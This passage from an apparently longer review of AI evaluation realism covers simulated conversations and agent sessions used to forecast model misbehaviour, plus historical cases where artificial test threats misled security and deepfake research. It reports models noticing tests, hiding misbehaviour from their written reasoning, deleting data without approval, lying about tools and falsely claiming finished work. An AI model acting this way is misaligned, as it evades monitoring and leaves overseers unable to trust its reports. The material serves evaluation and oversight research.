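To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". The real conversations it misclassified as tests tended to involve homework or people trying out the model.

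The researchers also looked for reasoning about how the model might be monitored or graded. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of alignment tests. On this and a related measure, the simulated conversations were again close to the real ones.

Simulated conversations have an advantage here because everything before the last reply is real. The results are good evidence that the method avoids the clues found in most handwritten tests, but conversations that look real can still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

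Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the live versions would be risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

The researchers then ran a discriminator test, in which a judge saw the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When the simulator had all of these, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

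The researchers had alternately adjusted the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so another judge might have noticed more. OpenAI's later reports, which use a newer judge, give 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The original session also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, which may be when a developer most needs the simulation to be accurate.

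Some evidence suggests that these simulations predict real behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its series, the simulation forecast more severe unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of employees' real use found increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated sessions started from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on use of the older model.

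The forecast for the next major release was that severe misbehaviour would fall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra had 53 per cent fewer flags than Sol across all tasks, and 57 per cent fewer when tasks in which either model raised the possibility were left out. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can only account for suspicions that a model writes down, and the same report found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

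OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6 per cent figure more informative about evaluation awareness, because the original sessions came from other models. But the judge had to choose between two transcripts, and its difficulty doesn't show what Astra suspected while working.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat this work with OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat holds a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

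The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the models' rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size gives an estimate of about 3 or 30. In the main study's version of the comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

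WildChat prompts also triggered calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written them long before the model existed. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new fault, but they are less reliable for choosing between models. Tests with WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

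The grader uses a model's reasoning to judge dishonesty, and outsiders usually can't see that reasoning either. Hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty about three times worse.

WildChat did much worse on six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That ratio can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6, because that average covers eight categories, including these six. The ratio may instead be based on absolute differences between rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviours. But errors in these categories were also significantly larger on a separate score that allows for chance. This is to be expected, since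 WildChat contains almost no long tasks or tool use.

### Agreement with synthetic audits

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They collected the models' replies to 10,000 of its prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that audits models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

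This is odd because Petri tests for rare and serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human control, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday replies may reflect a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other explanation, which they call more cautious, is that ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, account for much of a model's overall Petri score.

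If the first explanation is correct, an easy test on ordinary chats can give testers early warning of serious misbehaviour. Under the second, both rankings may mostly measure general quality, and neither is a good guide to rare, serious failures. Ranking the models again using only Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour would help show which explanation is correct, because the agreement with WildChat should weaken if the second is.

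Model age could also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores improved over time, so the two methods would rank old and new models similarly even if they measured different things. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative.

The judge might also favour other OpenAI models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

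### Attackers and very rare failures

Most people in these conversations are ordinary users. A random sample includes people who attempt misuse in proportion to their numbers, but they wrote their messages for the old model. If the new model refuses a request, a real attacker can try something else, but the simulation stops after one reply. The main study also left out temporary chats and requests through OpenAI's API, which someone planning harm might well prefer to an ordinary chat that OpenAI may use for training.

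In the study's best forecast, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was also 15.9. But this is an overall rate, so it doesn't show how often a determined attacker who spends an afternoon on it will get such help.

Simulating one reply may also be too little to forecast the behaviour of agents that work for hours. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the main study covered chats. After its long-running model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI argued that tests should match both the length and the mix of real tasks. It built new tests from the incidents and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use.

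Simulations can miss very rare failures even when nobody is attacking. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, but a product that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. In OpenAI's experiments, the simulation could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

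Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about one subject, which make up one in 1,000 of all conversations, and only in one in 10,000 of those. A million simulated conversations on that subject would contain about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 then gives the overall rate of one in ten million. However, the developer has to know which subject to sample. If the failure depends on a tool that the old model didn't have, old conversations may also contain nothing that would trigger it.

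## How earlier mismatches were discovered

Researchers in computer security and image recognition tested defences on artificial threats long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. In several cases, they later found that these threats had misled them, sometimes after years of published results.

### A simulated air force base

An intrusion detection system watches a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. Real network traffic can contain private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base, including both ordinary use and attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the laboratory generated three weeks of training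 data and two weeks of test data for the 1999 comparison, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Two of the training weeks contained no attacks, according to the laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. These were for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else.

Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The best four caught between 40 and 55 per cent of the attacks they were designed to detect, with no more than ten false alarms a day. Many researchers later used the data to develop and compare new detectors.

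To make its simulated traffic realistic, the laboratory copied the mix of traffic and its hourly rates from a real base, added deliberate errors and generated emails with realistic pairs of words. In November 2000, McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that nobody had shown this was enough. False alarms come from ordinary traffic, so the simulated traffic needed to cause about as many false alarms as real traffic would. The laboratory had published no evidence that it did.

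McHugh, writing mainly about the 1998 data, gave several reasons to doubt the simulation. Real networks carry many stray and malformed packets (the small units computers send data in), and the simulation apparently left them out. On four days McHugh examined, traffic at the simulated base averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, although the base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The simulated attacks included 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine but only 64 probes for weaknesses, although probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice.

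McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results, and when considering whether it mattered, wrote "Perhaps and perhaps not." McHugh argued that the experimenters had to show that it didn't matter, for example with a pilot study.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) provided the missing evidence. Mahoney and Chan had noticed that their own detectors caught some attacks for reasons that made no sense. To find out how much the simulation itself exposed the attacks, they built a detector that they thought could not work. It checked one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in each packet that asked to open a connection. During training it recorded which values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm at any other value.

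The best version checked the third byte of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45 per cent), with 43 false alarms over the two weeks. That would have made it competitive with the top systems of 1999.

Another version of the detector used the packet's time-to-live counter, which commonly starts at 255 or 128 and drops by one at each router that passes the packet on. In the simulation, several unrelated attacks arrived with values of 253 or 126, which never appeared in the training traffic. Attack packets tended to have values one lower than ordinary packets, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines. The training traffic contained only nine values, so the detector treated 253 as an anomaly. It caught 24 attacks with four false alarms.

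In real life, attackers and ordinary users connect from many distances, and Mahoney and Chan found 177 values of the counter in traffic to a university server. They then mixed this traffic into the simulation, one real hour for each simulated hour. A value such as 253 was now likely to appear in training, so the detector could no longer use it to identify an attack, while other unusual values in harmless traffic set off alarms. The detector caught five attacks with 43 false alarms.

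The version that used the sender's address caught none. In the attack-free weeks of the simulation, only 29 outside addresses opened connections. The real server had 24,924, and 53 per cent of them appeared only in the second half of the recording. A new address therefore looks more suspicious in the simulation than on a public website, which gets new visitors all the time.

More serious detectors had relied on the same artefacts. LERAD, a detector that learns rules about connections, caught 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in the mixed data. The share of these detections made for a reason that fitted the attack rose from 56 to 83 per cent. Mahoney and Chan call their rules for judging whether a reason fitted somewhat subjective. Their real traffic also came from one server, mostly in 2002, so some of its differences from the simulation may be due to place and date. But neither limitation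 would explain why attacks and ordinary packets had different counters within the simulation.

Researchers kept using the data. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, published six years later, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described it as widely used despite its known artefacts. One reason was the lack of a replacement. Mahoney and Chan had looked for public recordings of real traffic, but these left out message contents to protect privacy.

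### Image classifiers that resisted only small changes

Starting in 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They came to simulate attackers, usually, with a program that could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Many trained classifiers against this program and, when the classifiers withstood it, treated the result as a general measure of robustness.

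*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested such classifiers on six attacks that they had not been trained on, including warping the picture and adding artificial fog or snow. A program adjusted the fog and snow to mislead the classifier as much as possible. Each score below is an average over several strengths of attack, and 100 means that the classifier did as well as the best ones trained against that attack. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel during training, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

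| Limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on pixel attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against the stand-in also helped against the unforeseen attacks up to a limit of 4. Beyond 8, it made the classifier less resistant to them, while the score on the pixel attack stayed high or rose. A developer who saw only that score would have chosen a limit of 16, which gives a weaker defence than a limit of 4.

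The classifiers trained with high limits were also less accurate on unaltered images, which could explain part of the fall but not all of it. Kang and colleagues trained another classifier with a limit on the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. It was only 68.3 per cent accurate on unaltered images but scored 50.5 on the unforeseen attacks.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues found, in an expanded version of this 2019 paper, that the pixel test could rank classifiers in the wrong order. A ResNet-50, a standard classifier, trained against pixel changes was right on 38.9 per cent of images under the pixel attack and 10.0 per cent under eight unforeseen attacks. A much larger classifier with no such training was right on 0.0 and 19.2 per cent respectively. A classifier can therefore fail the pixel test completely and still be the better choice against other attacks. The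 comparison doesn't show that training against pixel changes does harm, because the two classifiers also differ in size and training data.

Researchers also invented the fog and snow, and they let the attacking program see inside the classifier, so these scores don't predict how well a classifier would do against real attackers. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had already asked what real attackers do. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should give at least one convincing real situation in which attackers would face those rules. The video pirates described earlier faced no limit on how much they changed each pixel. Kang and colleagues point out that real attackers do sometimes alter pixels, as online advertisers did to get past ad blockers that had been trained on the previous generation of adverts.

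### Testing on malware from the past

Machine-learning researchers often shuffle their data and split it at random into training and test sets. For a malware detector, the test set then stands in for the programs it will meet after release. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-examined two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Published results for such detectors had reached an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, which left little room for improvement. The F1 score is

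2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of alarms that are correct and b is the share of malware that the detector catches.

The usual tests had two problems. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data, but after release a detector has to handle families that did not exist during training. The tests could also contain far too much malware. MaMaDroid's score of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86 per cent malware, while estimates for Android apps in general ranged from 6 to 18.8 per cent.

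Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware, and varied both conditions. Each test in the table has the same share of malware in its training data as in its test data. The last column uses the formula above to score a detector that calls every app malware.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
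| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Both detectors did far worse in the realistic test (last row) than under a random split. Splitting by date alone might not have revealed the problem (third row). With 90 per cent malware, both detectors still scored about 0.95 on later apps, but a detector that had learned nothing would have scored about the same.

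Dates can also mislead when researchers take malware from one source and harmless apps from another. If the harmless apps are newer, a detector can separate the two groups by looking for recently introduced Android functions, and so learn only to tell old apps from new ones. This is much like the shortcut described earlier, in which a prompt-injection detector learns the style of each dataset.

Pendlebury and colleagues found the mismatch when they sorted apps by dates already in the public collection. Other researchers had already warned about training on later data, but studies that followed their advice still made related mistakes. Pendlebury and colleagues include their own earlier work among the studies with unrealistic tests. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even classifiers retrained as new malware appears may not perform consistently over time.

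### Malware that could never run

Attackers also change their malware deliberately to avoid detection. DREBIN represents an app as a long list of ones and zeros that record which features it has. It is convenient to imitate an attacker by changing entries in the list, but not the app itself, until the detector classifies the app as harmless. If a detector learns to withstand such changes, its developer may conclude that it will withstand malware writers too.

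Suppose a much shorter list records whether an app asks for permission to send texts, whether its code sends them, and whether it contains a certain web address. Malware that runs up charges by sending texts has the list (1, 1, 1). A search program might find that (1, 0, 1) gets past the detector, but an app with that list can't send texts, so it can't run up charges that way. A real attacker might instead copy innocent code into the app to make it look ordinary, which could switch on 50 entries of a full-length list at once. A search limited to changing ten entries would miss that attack.

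A feasibility constraint exposes this mismatch by requiring every attack to end in a program that runs and still does its harm. A tester can check this by rebuilding the app and running it. A simulated attack that fails this check may still be useful for training. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on unrealistic attacks fully protected a botnet detector, though it hardly helped a malware detector.

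### Deepfakes from the laboratory and from social media

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording generated or altered with AI, often to make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Researchers mostly trained and tested deepfake detectors on collections they had made themselves by applying a few deepfake methods to carefully chosen videos. On these collections, many detectors seemed nearly perfect, with an AUROC close to 1.

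*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people flagged in 2024 as possibly fake, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they could not classify. The table shows the average AUROC of three freely available detectors for each medium.

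| Medium | Original test collections | Material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Chandra and colleagues describe these falls as 50, 48 and 45 per cent, although the video scores they list give a fall of about 41 per cent. The percentages also understate how poor the results are, because a detector whose score falls from 1.00 to 0.51 is barely better than guessing.

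The new material was probably harder than average, because people tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves. The detectors might therefore do better on a random sample of what circulates online. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole fall. When Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors further on 60 per cent of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best video detector's score rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio detector's from 0.58 to 0.92. The detectors had evidently lacked training examples of this kind. Image detectors improved much less, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from.

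Some errors point to particular gaps in the laboratory collections. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3 per cent less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. The further training reduced this difference to 5.4 per cent. Fakes that altered something other than a face remained difficult to detect, as did videos that mixed real and fake faces. In audio, background music, which people who make fakes commonly add, lowered accuracy by 17.9 per cent.

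Commercial detectors did better. The best December 2024 versions correctly classified 78 per cent of videos, 89 per cent of audio clips and 82 per cent of images. The audio figure may be too high, because the labellers had used commercial detectors to help decide some of the hardest clips. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained people would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, but they base this on how often their labellers agreed, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

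Those figures describe the fakes and detectors of 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026), which presents a new detector, reviewed later tests. On one collection of images that had fooled people, the leading detectors' performance fell to nearly chance. In another test, simple changes to picture quality defeated most of the freely available detectors. Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes also found a gap between laboratory and field results.

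### What gave the mismatches away

In most of these cases, a cheaper check could have revealed the problem sooner.

| Stand-in | What exposed the mismatch | What could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network traffic | A one-byte detector that rivalled the best systems | Running such a detector before releasing the data |
| Small pixel changes | Attacks left out of training | Asking which real attackers would accept the limit |
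| Random samples of malware | A date split with a realistic share of malware | The same test, since the dates were already available |
| Edited lists of app features | The requirement that the program still work | Rebuilding and running a few of the altered apps |
| Laboratory deepfakes | Fresh material from social media | Testing on fakes from a newer type of generator |

Running a very simple detector on the simulated data is the quickest of these checks, because it needs no real attacks. Lincoln Laboratory could have done this in 1999 with the data it had. The same check works for malware, where labeling everything malicious scores 0.95 on the unrealistic test, and for model organisms whose narrow training leaves readable traces. A good score is only a reason to investigate, since some attacks really can be identified from a single byte. One attack in the DARPA data forges its sender's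 address, and the simple detector still caught it after Mahoney and Chan added real traffic.

This check finds clues that appear in simulated attacks but not in real ones. It can't find attacks that are missing from the test. For example, a simple detector would not have shown that a classifier hardened against pixel changes was weak against snow. Finding that weakness required attacks from outside the training set, just as breaking many language-model defences that had withstood fixed tests required adaptive attackers. Splitting the data by date can also reveal missing attacks, but only those that had appeared by the time the data ended. The feasibility check instead removes attacks that nobody could carry out.

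Fresh field data can reveal both kinds of error, but it is expensive to collect and label, and it doesn't by itself show what went wrong. Chandra and colleagues needed the further training and an error analysis to tell outdated examples from difficult ones.

Three of the mismatches took years to discover. The DARPA data came out in 1998 and 1999, McHugh raised doubts in 2000, and the demonstration followed in 2003. Small pixel changes had been a standard test for about five years before Gilmer and colleagues questioned their relevance to security and Kang and colleagues measured the gap. One of the main laboratory collections of deepfakes dates from 2019, more than five years before it was compared with material from 2024. Researchers had published smaller collections of online deepfakes from 2021, so they could have made a similar comparison earlier.
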